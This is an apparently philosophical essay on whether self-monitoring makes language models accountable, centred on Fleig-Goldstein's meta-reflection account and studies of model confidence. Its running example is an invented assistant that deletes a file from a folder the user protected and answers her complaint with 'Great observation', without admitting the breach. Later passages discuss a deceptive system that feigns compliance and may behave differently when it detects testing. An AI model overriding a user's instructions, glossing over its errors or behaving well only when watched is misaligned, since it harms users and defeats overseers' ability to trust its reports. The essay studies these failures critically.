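# Is Self-Monitoring Enough for Accountability in Language Models?

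## The question and the notions it needs

In moral philosophy, someone is accountable if others can fairly praise or blame them for keeping or breaking a norm, and if they can answer to those others for it. Self-monitoring means that a system tracks its own states, reasoning or outputs, which includes detecting its own errors. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can find and fix some of their own mistakes. How much this ability helps make them accountable is an open question.

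A user asks an assistant to free up space on her computer and tells it not to touch a folder named Receipts. The assistant deletes a file in that folder. When she points this out, it restores the file intact and replies, "Great observation."

The assistant found the file she meant and reversed the deletion, so she has every document she had before. But it had overridden her instruction about her own papers, and its reply treats her complaint like a helpful suggestion from a colleague. The assistant does not admit that it broke her instruction, explain how that happened, or apologise.

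The case is modelled on an objection that Fleig-Goldstein (2026) raises against his own theory in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*. He argues that a system is committed to a norm exactly when it has "meta-reflection", the capacity to keep performing as well as it can by changing strategy when its own limits change. Yet language models often respond to a complaint about a bad mistake with a compliment, and before he answers the objection, he grants that more meta-reflection alone may not fix this. The question is whether better self-monitoring would be enough, or whether competence with social norms (knowing which norm applies, who may invoke it, and what a breach requires) needs further capacities, and if so, which ones.

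A language model generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text before it. The text it can process at once is its context window, which is finite. Here the window holds the instruction about Receipts, the list of files, the assistant's earlier messages and, later, the user's complaint. Models tend to use material from the middle of a long context badly, which Fleig-Goldstein counts among their characteristically inhuman failures. The assistant may therefore have deleted the file simply because the instruction was far back in a long session. Because the complaint is also text in the window, it can change what the assistant does for the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). Unless the product stores a note of the complaint somewhere, the next conversation starts without it.

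Training changes a model's weights. After a long first stage on general text, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples or on people's ratings of its answers, which shifts how it tends to respond. Fleig-Goldstein remarks that developers can fine-tune a model to apologise ad nauseam. The user would therefore have learned rather little from the word "sorry" in the assistant's reply.

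Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, a technique called chain of thought. Fleig-Goldstein admits that nobody is entirely clear why it works, but suggests that the written steps give the model something to scrutinise and revise, which leaves more room for self-monitoring. For example, an assistant that writes "this path is inside Receipts" before issuing the delete command has a chance to stop.

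### What "producing accountability" could mean

The claim that self-monitoring produces accountability has at least three readings, and evidence for one of them can be nearly useless for another.

Accountability could mean that the system itself is a fit target of blame, which takes more than having caused the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion she had no reason to expect, and who may not be to blame for it. Many philosophers now hold that being blameworthy means being an appropriate object of resentment, and some specify when resentment is appropriate. For Rosen, the wrongdoer must have shown an objectionable pattern of concern and must deserve to suffer for it. For Strabbing, she must have shown too little good will and have been able to show more. It is hard to claim that a program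 that deleted a receipt meets either standard.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides views on whether an AI system could ever be a moral agent into accommodating and sceptical ones. Accommodating views allow that a sufficiently complex functional organisation could give an AI system the rationality and normative judgement that moral agency needs. On sceptical views, current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding, or the ability to act for reasons rather than merely in accordance with them. Fleig-Goldstein takes an accommodating view. He thinks that nobody will be able to identify beliefs and desires from a model's internals in the foreseeable future, so he looks for conditions of responsibility that an experimenter can check in its behaviour.

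A more modest reading is that self-monitoring enables the system to take part in the practice of blaming and answering. It would have to recognise a complaint as a complaint, give its reasons, and accept that they fall short when they do. Full participation would also include blaming others, for example by objecting when a second user starts wiping the first user's folder. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates answerability, an obligation to justify and explain, from blameworthiness, which is being a fitting target of resentment or similar attitudes. It applies the distinction to the principal who must answer for an AI agent's agenda. The principal owes an answer first, and is open to blame only if that answer neither justifies nor excuses what happened. Applied to the assistant, the distinction allows for a system that answers well ("I took the file for a duplicate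 and did not check it against your instruction") even though nobody thinks it deserves resentment.

Fleig-Goldstein's paper moves between these two readings. Its abstract is about AI systems as accountable agents, but its reply to the apology objection ends with a weaker notion, the ability to "participate meaningfully in social practices of accountability". An argument could establish that ability without settling any question of desert.

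The claim could also mean that self-monitoring would give people someone to hold to account. Work on AI governance mostly concerns this kind of accountability. *No One to Blame* (2026) and *Follow the Norm* (2026) both start from Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) gives the example of the Magna Carta of 1215. The barons elected twenty-five of their number as the forum, and any four of them could bring a grievance to the king and claim redress, backed by military force. For AI, Kun proposes that the forum question a responsible party, such as the developer, and he insists that accountability requires sanctions.

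On this last reading, the assistant needs no social skill. The user needs a company that keeps a log of what the assistant did, a person there who has to reply to her, and some penalty or repair at the end. Self-monitoring could help by improving the log. A graceful apology from the assistant would add nothing, and it might do harm if it led her to think the assistant was the accountable party. *Follow the Norm* warns that human-like presentation encourages users to treat AI systems as accountable persons. For cases in which nobody can find an owner, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends ways for third parties and the state to hold the AI itself accountable. Even then, they can restrict or shut down a system without supposing that it deserves resentment.

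The missing apology in the Receipts case is primarily a failure of participation. It is harder to say whether something could participate sincerely without also being an appropriate target of blame, and the answer depends on what blame is.

### Reactive attitudes

Much of the modern discussion goes back to *Freedom and Resentment*, a lecture by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962). Strawson drew attention to the gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt feelings of people who are directly involved with one another. He called these reactive attitudes, and took them to be responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that others show us. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it in contempt, but only the contempt will make me resent him in the ordinary way. The attitudes also include indignation on behalf of other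 people and, towards ourselves, guilt, remorse and obligation.

Strawson adds that with a good deal of behaviour, such as rudeness or studied indifference, the injury is mainly or entirely in the attitude shown. So the user may still mind after the file is restored, even though she has lost nothing. In Strawson's account, to ask for forgiveness is partly to acknowledge that the attitude one showed could properly be resented, and partly to repudiate it, and the assistant's reply of "Great observation" does neither. All this presupposes that the assistant had an attitude to show, which a sceptic will deny.

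Resentment can be out of place for two reasons, which Gary Watson later called "excuse" and "exemption". An excuse ("he didn't know", "he was pushed") removes resentment for one act without changing the person's standing. An exemption means that we can't reasonably demand regard from the person, at least for a time; Strawson's examples include young children and people with severe mental illness. We take what he called the objective attitude towards people we exempt, and see them as something "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Suppose that the instruction about Receipts had dropped out of the context window before the deletion. That looks like an excuse if the assistant is the kind of thing that can owe regard. If it isn't, no excuse is needed, and the sensible response is to fix it, as we would a faulty thermostat.

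Users' feelings do not decide between these, since people also get angry at printers. Conversely, Strawson noted that we can take an objective attitude toward a normal adult for a while, as a refuge from the strains of involvement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a well-known worry that his approach seems to explain being responsible by our practice of holding people responsible, so that no practice could ever be mistaken. Assistants would then become blameworthy as soon as enough people resented them. Wallace's version avoids this result. He agrees that facts about responsibility depend on our practices, but he finds in those practices a commitment to fairness, so we can ask whether it is fair to blame a given target.

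### Three senses of self-monitoring

"Self-monitoring" is also ambiguous, and here the differences are ones that an experimenter could measure.

Detecting an error is the least demanding sense. In the invented case, the user mostly detected the error herself, and the assistant confirmed it. A better monitor would have caught the deletion before she did.

Changing strategy because of an error goes further than repairing it. Putting one file back is a repair, whereas a change of strategy would be, say, checking every later deletion against the list of protected folders. Fleig-Goldstein illustrates the difference with certain image generators that, when asked for a room with no elephant, draw one with an elephant. If the user points this out, they apologise and produce a "corrected" picture that also contains an elephant, because whatever produced the first one hasn't changed. Newer models do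 better on this request, he says, but still fail in analogous ways.

A system may also report on its own states. The assistant might state why it deleted the file, or how sure it is that the rest of the folder is intact. Such a report can be fluent but false, since a model can generate a plausible reason after the fact. Fleig-Goldstein treats a system's statements about its commitments as, at best, evidence that can be overridden, and prefers to change the system's circumstances and watch what it does. He mentions a parallel in dogs. Experiments indicate that a dog looks guilty because it anticipates a scolding, even when it has done nothing wrong, though owners often read the look as a confession. A chatbot's apology could likewise be a response to the user's displeasure, whether or not the chatbot was at fault.

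An assistant could have either of these abilities without the other. It could avoid the folder from then on but be unable to say why, or it could explain its mistake accurately and then repeat it an hour later.

In each sense, the system monitors itself, but I think self-monitoring can still take the user into account, depending on what counts as an error. A system can in principle check for errors that concern the assistant and the user, such as overriding what she asked, as well as errors that concern the disk, such as deleting the wrong file. A defender of self-monitoring can therefore argue that detection is enough once ignored instructions and broken promises are on the list of errors. The critic replies that the competence in dispute is the ability to draw up that list and to know what each error calls for, so monitoring presupposes it.

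### Kinds of norm, and being committed to one

The right response to a breach depends partly on the kind of norm. Epistemic norms govern belief and reasoning. They require, for example, fitting confidence to the evidence and dropping claims that turn out to be false. Moral norms govern how we must treat others, and on most views they bind people even if no one around them complies. Social norms are rules of conduct that people in a group follow partly because they expect others to do the same and to hold them to it. Fleig-Goldstein's list, "ethical, rational, or conventional", roughly matches these three kinds.

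The Receipts case can involve all three kinds of norm. If the assistant had assured the user, without looking, that the folder was untouched, it would have broken an epistemic norm. Overriding her decision about her own papers may be a moral wrong, if the assistant can commit one. Answering a complaint with a compliment breaks a social norm. An epistemic mistake often needs only a correction. Someone who gets a sum wrong in conversation, for example, gives the right figure and moves on. Fleig-Goldstein's main examples of language models that stick to a right answer, or fail to fix a wrong one, come from arithmetic and making pictures, where people mostly want a correction. It takes further argument to get from these examples to norms that, when broken, leave something owed to a person.

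Conforming to a norm is different from being committed to it. An assistant that has never deleted anything from a protected folder conforms to the user's instruction, but perhaps only because the occasion never arose. Fleig-Goldstein argues that conformity is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. It is not necessary because we hold people to account when they fail to conform, and it is not sufficient because the act must also stand in the right relation to the agent. He therefore sorts cases by commitment. A committed agent deserves praise for complying and is, on the face of it, blameworthy for violating the norm. Without commitment, compliance is mere conformance and violation is incompetence, for which nobody is morally accountable.

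A stronger tendency to comply with a norm does not amount to commitment, and neither does a tendency to acquire that tendency. A person may be disposed to become a compulsive scroller of social media without thinking that she ought to be one. Fleig-Goldstein takes his positive condition from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, who holds that someone committed to a norm must be prepared, on failing to live up to it, to be self-critical or accept criticism from another, and to try to do better. Suppose that the assistant that deleted the file criticized the deletion in its written reasoning, resolved to check paths in future, did so, and still replied "Great observation." It could count as committed to the user's instruction even though she heard none of the criticism, because the condition requires only self-criticism or acceptance of another's criticism, not both.

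## Meta-reflection as a test of commitment to a norm

If someone supposedly tends to smoke after dinner but doesn't on an ordinary evening when she has cigarettes, we have some reason to doubt that she has the tendency. Bilgrami (2010) holds in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment* that commitments are different, because a person can fail to live up to a commitment, even frequently, and still have it, provided that she tries to do better. It is hard to check whether a machine is trying to do better. If the assistant never mentions the deleted receipt again, it may be trying, or it may have dropped the matter. Fleig-Goldstein proposes meta-reflection as a test that an experimenter can carry out.

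One could instead treat a commitment as a belief about what one ought to do, and search the model for that belief. Researchers have looked for beliefs with probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether it treats a sentence as true. Fleig-Goldstein cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who showed that such probes can fail when the sentences are simply negated. Hofweber and colleagues use a model's outputs, equating its confidence in a claim with the probability that it will assent to the claim, excluding irrelevant replies. As they acknowledge, this only works for a model whose sole aim is to report the truth, because a model that lies or spares someone's feelings will assent to things it does not believe. Neuroscientists cannot yet identify people's beliefs from brain activity either. A brain decoder might one day detect the thought that the dog is on the mat,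 but it is much harder to tell whether the person believes, wants or dreads it.

These doubts are about existing methods, which someone may improve. Fleig-Goldstein's own test does not depend on whether anyone does. He stays neutral on whether a responsible agent needs inner beliefs at all. If it does, he thinks the right behaviour would reveal them, much as a good score on a recall test shows that someone has at least that much memory, whatever her neurons are doing.

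### Doing one's best within limits

The test builds on resource-rationality. We usually judge a strategy by how well it serves a goal in a given environment. Resource-rationality also considers the limits of whoever carries the strategy out, so a chess player can be doing her best even if she lacks the time to find a better move. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, writes the value of running a program π as V(π) = U(π) − C(π), where U measures how well the program does the task and C measures the resources it uses. In a simpler version, he drops C and excludes any program that exceeds a fixed resource limit.

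The agent does not need to calculate any of this. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) explain many biases in human judgement as the efficient use of a limited brain, and they attribute most of the optimising to evolution and learning. They present the idea as a method for building models of the mind and deny that it is a new standard for judging people. Fleig-Goldstein uses it in a way that is much closer to judging people.

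In his framework, the experimenter fixes the goal and the environment, as a psychologist does when she sets up a game with a scoring rule. A strategy is a pattern of observable choices, such as moves in the game or answers to questions. A constraint is any material fact about the system that impedes its performance, such as low blood sugar, the number of layers in a neural network, or a misleading sentence in a model's context window.

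If constraints are this broad, every system is doing its best relative to some set of them. Something in a careless system's make-up causes its carelessness, and if that counts as a constraint too, the system could not have done better. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this. He requires researchers to find the material fact behind an error, so that they can't define the error away, and he cares more about how constrained a system is than about whether it deserves the label "rational". His companion paper, *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (2026), compares the method with Newtonian research on gravity. When people fall short of the best possible behaviour, the gap is evidence of a limit that the model of the mind has left out.

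A system has an unbounded capacity for meta-reflection if it stays resource-rational no matter which of its constraints an experimenter changes. Its capacity is bounded if it stays resource-rational for changes to only some of them.

Fleig-Goldstein gives the definition in words; the following notation is not his. Let F(C) be the set of strategies that are feasible under a set of constraints C. Let U(s) be how well strategy s achieves the goal in the given environment, and let σ(C) be the strategy that the system actually uses under C. Then the system has meta-reflection over a tested range R when

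σ(C′) ∈ argmax { U(s) : s ∈ F(C′) }, for every C′ in R.

In other words, for every altered constraint set C′ in the range R, the system uses one of the best strategies feasible under C′. The capacity is unbounded if R contains every possible alteration. The experimenter must decide what belongs in C′ before seeing the result. If she could add "does not switch strategies" afterwards, a system that never switched would always pass.

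### A worked example

Suppose the assistant sorts scanned receipts into business and private expenses, and the experimenter scores it only on accuracy. It has a shortcut that takes 2 steps per receipt and is right 70% of the time, an exact method that takes 8 steps and is right 95% of the time, and a double-checked method that takes 20 steps and is right 99% of the time. With 4 steps allowed, only the shortcut is feasible. With 10, the shortcut and the exact method are feasible, and the exact method is better. With 30, all three are feasible and double-checking is best. Here is how four systems might behave.

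| System | 4 steps allowed | 10 steps allowed | 30 steps allowed | Falls short at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | shortcut | exact | double-checked | nowhere |
| B | shortcut | shortcut | shortcut | 10 and 30 |
| C | shortcut | exact | exact | 30 |
| D | exact (runs out of steps) | exact | double-checked | 4 |

An experimenter who allowed only 10 steps could not tell A, C and D apart, and one who allowed only 4 would rate B as highly as A. Only A has meta-reflection over the whole tested range. C copes with harder conditions but doesn't use extra room, while D uses extra room but doesn't cope with harder conditions. Fleig-Goldstein thinks that people often resemble D. For example, someone multiplying large numbers can use the same procedure on larger ones if she has more scratch paper, but the procedure may fail if she has too little.

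Changing strategy is not enough to show meta-reflection, because the new strategy may be worse. For example, a system given 30 steps might drop the exact method for the shortcut. Keeping the same strategy is not always a failure either. If the budget goes from 10 steps to 12, the exact method is still the best available, so a system should keep using it. But doing so is not evidence of meta-reflection, because the change made the task no harder and made no better method available.

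The verdict on C depends on how the experimenter accounts for steps. If the experimenter deducts half a percentage point per step, the exact method scores 95 − 4 = 91 and the double-checked method scores 99 − 10 = 89, so C is right to ignore the extra steps. Icard describes a similar problem from Russell and Subramanian, in which a machine reads postcodes with several neural networks and must dispatch each parcel before the next arrives. If the deadline is fixed, the machine should run the best network that can finish in time. If the deadline is uncertain, it can do better by running several faster networks in order of increasing quality. We therefore need to know which limit a system was under before we can say that it failed to switch methods.

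A programmer could reproduce A's row in the table with one rule: use the shortcut below 8 steps, the exact method from 8 to 19, and double-checking from 20. So A need not do anything most people would call reflection. But the rule breaks down when something changes that the programmer did not foresee. If a memory fault cut the exact method's accuracy to 60%, the shortcut would be best at 10 steps, but the rule would still select the exact method. A system that tracked its own error rate could detect the drop and switch to the shortcut. Self-monitoring is therefore not part of the definition, but it can widen the range of changes a system can handle.

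Fleig-Goldstein sees the relation in much the same way. He recommends designs that track how well several strategies perform and use whichever has been doing best, though he regards meta-reflection as the broader capacity. A laptop that enters low-battery mode has adapted to a constraint without comparing any strategies. A system can also compare strategies badly and keep choosing the wrong one.

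### How strong a commitment is

Meta-reflection comes in degrees, and Fleig-Goldstein thinks commitment does too. He imagines three vegans. The first avoids animal products but will eat them out of politeness, or when she is very hungry and nothing else is available. The second would eat them only if she were starving on a desert island. The third would rather die on the island than eat them. All three have some commitment to veganism, and the third clearly has the most.

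He compares commitments by the constraints under which each breaks down. Let B(x) be the set of constraints under which x no longer does the best it can. Then x has a stronger commitment than y if B(x) ⊊ B(y), which means that every constraint that breaks x also breaks y, and at least one other constraint breaks y but not x. In the receipt example, C is more committed to accurate sorting than B, because C falls short only at 30 steps and B falls short at both 10 and 30.

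C and D cannot be ranked, since each fails where the other succeeds. The same is true of a vegan who eats meat only when a restaurant has nothing else and one who eats it only to avoid an awkward scene. Counting failures would not help, because hunger and embarrassment have no common measure. Strength of commitment is therefore a partial order, in which some pairs can be ranked and others cannot. This seems right for people, and it means that an engineer cannot in general summarise a model's commitment to a norm such as honesty in a single score.

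In a harder case, two people would both eat meat on the island. One thinks it is wrong but does it anyway, which Fleig-Goldstein describes as a bounded commitment to an unbounded goal. The other accepts a norm with an exception for survival, which he describes as an unbounded commitment to a bounded goal. They behave alike while they starve, but he predicts that they would respond differently to a drug that increases grit or to vegan documentaries that increase their motivation. The first person may then refuse the meat, but the second will still eat it because her norm permits it.

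The drug makes a better test than the documentaries. A documentary might persuade the second person that her exception was a mistake, and she would then refuse the meat as well. An observer couldn't tell her apart from someone who already accepted the stricter norm and only needed more resolve. A similar problem would arise if developers retrained a model after a failure, since an observer couldn't tell whether they had removed an obstacle or given the model a new goal. Fleig-Goldstein avoids this problem by using deployed models, whose weights stay fixed, and testing them mostly through changes to their prompts.

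### Why meta-reflection should amount to commitment

His argument that meta-reflection is sufficient has two premises.

1. To be committed to a goal is to keep pursuing it despite setbacks and to improve when one can.
2. A system with unbounded meta-reflection does both. When its constraints tighten, it moves to the best strategy still open to it, and when they loosen, it takes up a better one.

Such a system is therefore committed to the goal. The same reasoning applies to limited commitments. Someone who recycles until it becomes too difficult is committed to recycling, and we can judge the extent of her commitment by the point at which she stops.

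Fleig-Goldstein adds that a fully meta-reflective system must also work to expand its resources, because otherwise systems that do so would outcompete it. This follows from the definition only if acquiring resources is one of the feasible strategies. System A passes every test in the table without trying to get more steps.

The first premise is the questionable one. It includes the part of Bilgrami's condition about trying to do better but omits the part about self-criticism or accepting criticism. It also doesn't require the receipt sorter to know that it is committed to accuracy. Bilgrami argues that people cannot fail to know their own commitments, since nobody can try to live up to something she doesn't know she has.

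Meta-reflection also conflicts with Bilgrami's view at a more basic level. Fleig-Goldstein accepts Bilgrami's argument that no disposition, however high its order, adds up to a commitment. Yet he defines meta-reflection entirely by what a system would do if its constraints changed, which is what philosophers ordinarily mean by a disposition. He calls it a richer behavioural concept than the simple dispositions of traditional behaviourism. It is richer, but Bilgrami's objection applies to complex dispositions too. In *Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, a review of Bilgrami's book, Bar-On explains that Bilgrami conceives of commitments in thoroughly value-laden, non-naturalistic terms and contrasts them with causal and functional states that we plausibly share with animals and very young children. Meta-reflection seems to be one of those states.

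Fleig-Goldstein can reply that he never claimed to say what commitment is. He compares his proposal to Newell and Simon's hypothesis that a system is intelligent if it can search a space of possible solutions using heuristics. They were making an empirical claim about which systems are intelligent, not defining the word. Likewise, meta-reflection and commitment might always occur together even if they are different things. This position is coherent, but the evidence for it has to come from cases in which we can recognise a commitment independently of meta-reflection. The vegans help because we already know roughly what it is like for a person to hold a norm and be tempted to break it, whereas we have no comparable knowledge of a receipt sorter.

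The argument that meta-reflection is necessary starts from dependability. A genuine commitment holds up when it is tested, and people who share norms need to rely on one another. A system without sufficiently strong meta-reflection gives up when things get difficult or ignores chances to improve, so it has, in his words, "at most a flimsy aspiration". He finds support in Bratman's theory that intentions are stable, partial plans that help limited agents coordinate over time. An agent has to adapt to obstacles to keep to such a plan and use opportunities as they come up to fill it in.

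Trying to do better is much less demanding than doing the best one can. Consider a novice carer who is devoted to her patient. She takes every criticism to heart and improves each week, but she never finds the best procedure for the time and equipment she has. Bilgrami would count her as committed, but on a strict reading of the definition she is not. Fleig-Goldstein can reply by treating her inexperience as a further constraint. She may be doing her best given that constraint, and if training removes it and her work improves, she resembles the vegan who holds out once she has more grit. But without some limit, this reply would count anyone who fails as committed, including people who don't care.

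Bilgrami would resist the necessity claim even more firmly. He describes a woman who believes that she believes her health is fine, while her friends can see from her behaviour that she is anxious about it. He argues that she has the belief, understood as a commitment, along with a conflicting one that she is unaware of, so her anxious behaviour is not evidence that she lacks the commitment. If he is right, a person may have a commitment that her conduct barely reflects. Fleig-Goldstein could answer that accountability requires commitments that dependably guide conduct. It is reasonable to want that from a system that handles other people's files, but this is a different notion of commitment from Bilgrami's, and Fleig-Goldstein would need a separate argument for why blame should depend on it.

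### Two cases from AI systems

The text in a language model's context window is part of its material state, so rewriting a prompt counts as an intervention on the model's constraints. A false statement from the user can make a task harder, just as a weight on someone's ankle makes running harder.

Fleig-Goldstein's main example of success compares an earlier and a later OpenAI model. GPT-3 would answer that 3 + 3 = 6, but when the user replied "No, it's 7", it might agree and apologise. GPT-4 kept to 6. He takes this to show that GPT-4 had moved away from a general strategy of deferring to the user and had put truth first, so that it had a real though bounded commitment to norms of rationality. He also uses the case against the idea that training by reward can produce only habits, because, he points out, a model that naively tries to please people won't really please them.

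One exchange is not enough to show this, because a model that rejected every correction would also have kept to 6. Testing whether GPT-4 was adjusting its strategy would also require a true correction, in which the model starts from an answer of 7 and is told that it should be 6. A system committed to getting the sum right should reject the false correction and accept the true one. Even this would be an easy test, since almost all the training text that mentions 3 + 3 gives the same answer.

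Fleig-Goldstein's example of failure is an image generator that keeps drawing an elephant in a room that should have none. The first wrong picture is weak evidence against commitment, because a committed agent can make mistakes. Repeating the error counts for more, because the user's complaint has given the system exactly the information it needs. Fleig-Goldstein distinguishes failing to do the task, failing to learn from the failure, and failing to learn how to learn. He thinks a system could have either of the first two problems and still have some commitment, but a system that fails at every level has none. The system's repeated apologies don't show commitment, because the test is whether the pictures change.

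These results describe particular systems at particular times, so the method should stay useful for longer than the findings. In the Receipts case, an evaluator would watch how the assistant treats the next protected folder after a longer conversation, perhaps with a user who wrongly insists that the folder was never off limits.

### Which failures excuse

A system with bounded commitments will sometimes fail. Fleig-Goldstein argues that how people should respond depends on the constraint that caused the failure. If the constraint is excusable, the system did something wrong but is not to blame. If it is forgivable, the system is to blame but keeps its standing as a competent agent. If the constraint undermines competence, the system loses that standing, and nobody can hold it morally accountable.

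He illustrates this with a driver who misses a change in the speed limit. If another car was overtaking her illegally as she passed the sign, and she needed all her attention to stay safe, her mistake is plausibly excusable. If she was overwhelmed by problems at work, she deserves a ticket but should keep her licence. If she was drunk, and then does the same thing twice more, she should lose her licence.

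He sorts constraints into these classes mainly by whether the agent can change them. People cannot reasonably give themselves perfect memories, so some forgetting is excusable. But they can reasonably learn to leave their work problems at the office, so a lapse there is forgivable if they improve. Competence-undermining constraints are those that prevent an agent from improving enough.

But then the agent can't do much about either the excusable constraints or the competence-undermining ones. The difference between them must depend on how well an agent has to perform in a given role, and mutability does not determine that. In Fleig-Goldstein's own example, we would throw away a pocket calculator that was wrong one time in a hundred, but it is unclear what to say about a language model that invents 1% of its facts. The answer depends on what people use the model for. He presents mutability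 as only part of the explanation, and allows that some of the distinctions may be pragmatic conventions.

For AI systems, it also matters what counts as the agent's own ability to change. Suppose the assistant deleted the receipt because the instruction was far back in a long conversation. It cannot change how it handles long texts, which suggests an excuse. But it could have listed the protected folders in a note and checked it before each deletion. If that strategy was feasible, the failure looks forgivable. If the assistant keeps deleting protected files after several complaints, its competence is in doubt, and the user should stop giving it access.

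On Fleig-Goldstein's view, an agent that persistently fails to adjust lacks the capacity to do so, and an agent without that capacity is not accountable. A surprising consequence is that no competent agent is beyond forgiveness. We may still lock up people or shut down systems that persistently fail to adjust, but to exclude them from the practice, not because they deserve it. Many people would say that some wrongdoers understand the norm and choose to ignore it. Fleig-Goldstein recognises this difficulty and invites others to extend the account to cover it.

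### Robustness and toasters

Fleig-Goldstein argues that meta-reflection differs from robustness because robustness covers changes that have nothing to do with commitment. Engineers already test for robustness by checking whether systems keep working when conditions change. Someone who stays vegan in both Portland and Berlin is robust, but if the two cities are equally easy for vegans, we can't learn from her success how she would cope with difficulty. Similarly, a new sofa would not test a promise to wait for one's partner before watching the next episode, but a cliffhanger would, because it makes waiting harder.

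This is a fair distinction, but it makes the experimenter's job harder. She has to know that an intervention made the task more difficult even when performance stayed the same, because otherwise she cannot tell a system that adapted from one that the intervention never affected. Fleig-Goldstein compares the first kind of system to a duck that holds its speed against a current by paddling harder under the water. The experimenter might look for a change of tactics or longer processing times, check whether similar systems do worse under the same conditions, or make the intervention more severe until performance drops.

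A different objection is that the account attributes commitments to too many things. One example is a smart toaster that finds a way to toast bread even after someone unplugs it, fetches bread from the bread box, and orders more online when the box is empty. Fleig-Goldstein agrees that the toaster is committed to toasting bread, and he is willing to say something similar about a stream that finds its way round an obstacle. He sees no sharp line in nature between things that have commitments and things that don't. Dogs that resist food on the table have limited commitments too. He says a capacity for weak commitments is not enough to make any of these a responsible agent.

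However, his own ordering does not imply that the toaster's commitment is weak. The strength of a commitment depends on which constraints stop a system from pursuing its goal. If everything that stops the toaster would also stop a human baker, but a power cut would stop only the baker, then the toaster is more committed to toasting. Fleig-Goldstein also says that such systems pursue only limited kinds of goals, and that meta-reflection becomes psychological when the goal is a norm of rationality or ethics. This is a better reply than calling the toaster's commitment weak, but it means that responsible agents differ from toasters in what they are committed to, and more meta-reflection of the toaster's kind would not remove that difference.

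### Whose goal is it?

The test therefore depends heavily on the goal, which the experimenter chose. Icard points out that the utilities in such a model can stand for pleasure, evolutionary fitness, or a score that a psychologist imposes, among other things. They meaningfully belong to the agent in only some of these cases. Lieder and Griffiths note that some apparent errors in laboratory tasks arise because people were pursuing a different goal from the one the experimenter intended. Fleig-Goldstein stipulates goals to avoid speculating about what a system really wants. He still holds that a system that shows meta-reflection toward the stipulated goal has a commitment to that goal.

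The same behaviour can serve more than one goal. Suppose system A's real aim is to agree with the person who reviews its sorting. As long as the reviewer makes no mistakes, agreeing with her and sorting accurately require the same method at every budget, so the experiment cannot distinguish the two goals. It could distinguish them if she made a mistake, such as filing a family dinner as a business expense. A test of meta-reflection can therefore at most provide evidence that a system is committed to one goal rather than to the specific alternatives that the experiment distinguished from it.

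The most worrying case is a deceptive system that recycles to seem virtuous so that it can mislead people later. Fleig-Goldstein replies that this system still has a bounded commitment to recycling, as a subgoal of a higher commitment to deceive. He adds that once an experimenter has observed meta-reflection, it follows deductively that the system has some bounded commitment, and no later evidence can overturn that conclusion. Only the extent of the commitment remains uncertain, as it does with a friend you have seen recycle a few times.

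The deduction is valid only if meta-reflection is sufficient for commitment, so it cannot independently support that claim. The reply is also hard to reconcile with his account of praise. He holds that an agent deserves praise when it complies with a norm it is committed to, but few of us would praise the deceiver for recycling. He could say that the deceiver's commitment is too fragile, because it lapses when nobody is watching. To confirm this, an experimenter would have to test the system when it had no sign of being watched, which is difficult if it can tell a test from ordinary use.

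The sufficiency argument left out the part of Bilgrami's condition that would help here. A person committed to recycling who throws a bottle in the wrong bin will criticise herself for it. The deceiver would regret only that someone saw. Both will put the next bottle in the right bin, so a record of performance alone may not reveal the difference.

In the Receipts case, an experimenter might stipulate the goal of leaving the folder alone. The assistant could then pass every test she devised and still treat the user's complaint as a helpful tip. Under the definition, she could also stipulate another goal, such as responding properly to a person whose instruction the assistant has overridden. But she could not write a rule for scoring the responses without already knowing what the social norm requires.

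## What self-monitoring in language models detects

Experimenters need an independent way to identify a model's mistakes before they can test whether it notices them. They often use an answer key, but they can also compare the model's report of its internal state with a measurement of that state, or check its conduct against a list of instructions. The choice of method matters for the Receipts case because a model could be very good at spotting wrong answers and still not notice that it had overridden someone.

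### Knowing when it is likely to be wrong

Most research on self-monitoring concerns confidence. The 2025 review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* distinguishes between the calibration and the sensitivity of a model's confidence. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches the model's accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It is sensitive if the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no sensitivity, so users can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

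Larger models tend to do better on both, but researchers disagree about whether models recognise the gaps in their knowledge. A later review, *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), describes tests in which commercial models were more sensitive than people, for example when predicting American football results. Many of these tests used fewer than 50 examples.

A model can score well without relying on self-knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a model becomes more reliable if it lowers its confidence on questions that look difficult. An outsider who knew nothing about the model could make the same adjustment.

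Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tried to rule this out with two games. In the Delegate Game, a model is meant to maximise its team's score by either answering each hard question or passing it to a teammate whose record it has seen. Ackerman had already marked each model's answers to the same questions against an answer key, so he could check whether it passed on the ones it had got wrong. After he controlled for surface cues such as topic, length and rated difficulty, the correlation between getting a question right beforehand and choosing to answer it never rose above 0.3, where 1 would be perfect, for any of 17 models on any of four question sets.

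Comparing the models' choices with whether their answers were correct may understate what they can do, because their internal confidence may be a poor guide to the right answer. Ackerman therefore also compared their choices with how widely they had spread their probabilities over the options, and found a correlation of nearly 0.5 for the best model. But several models misread obvious cues. For instance, they passed more questions with numerical answers to their teammate, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets.

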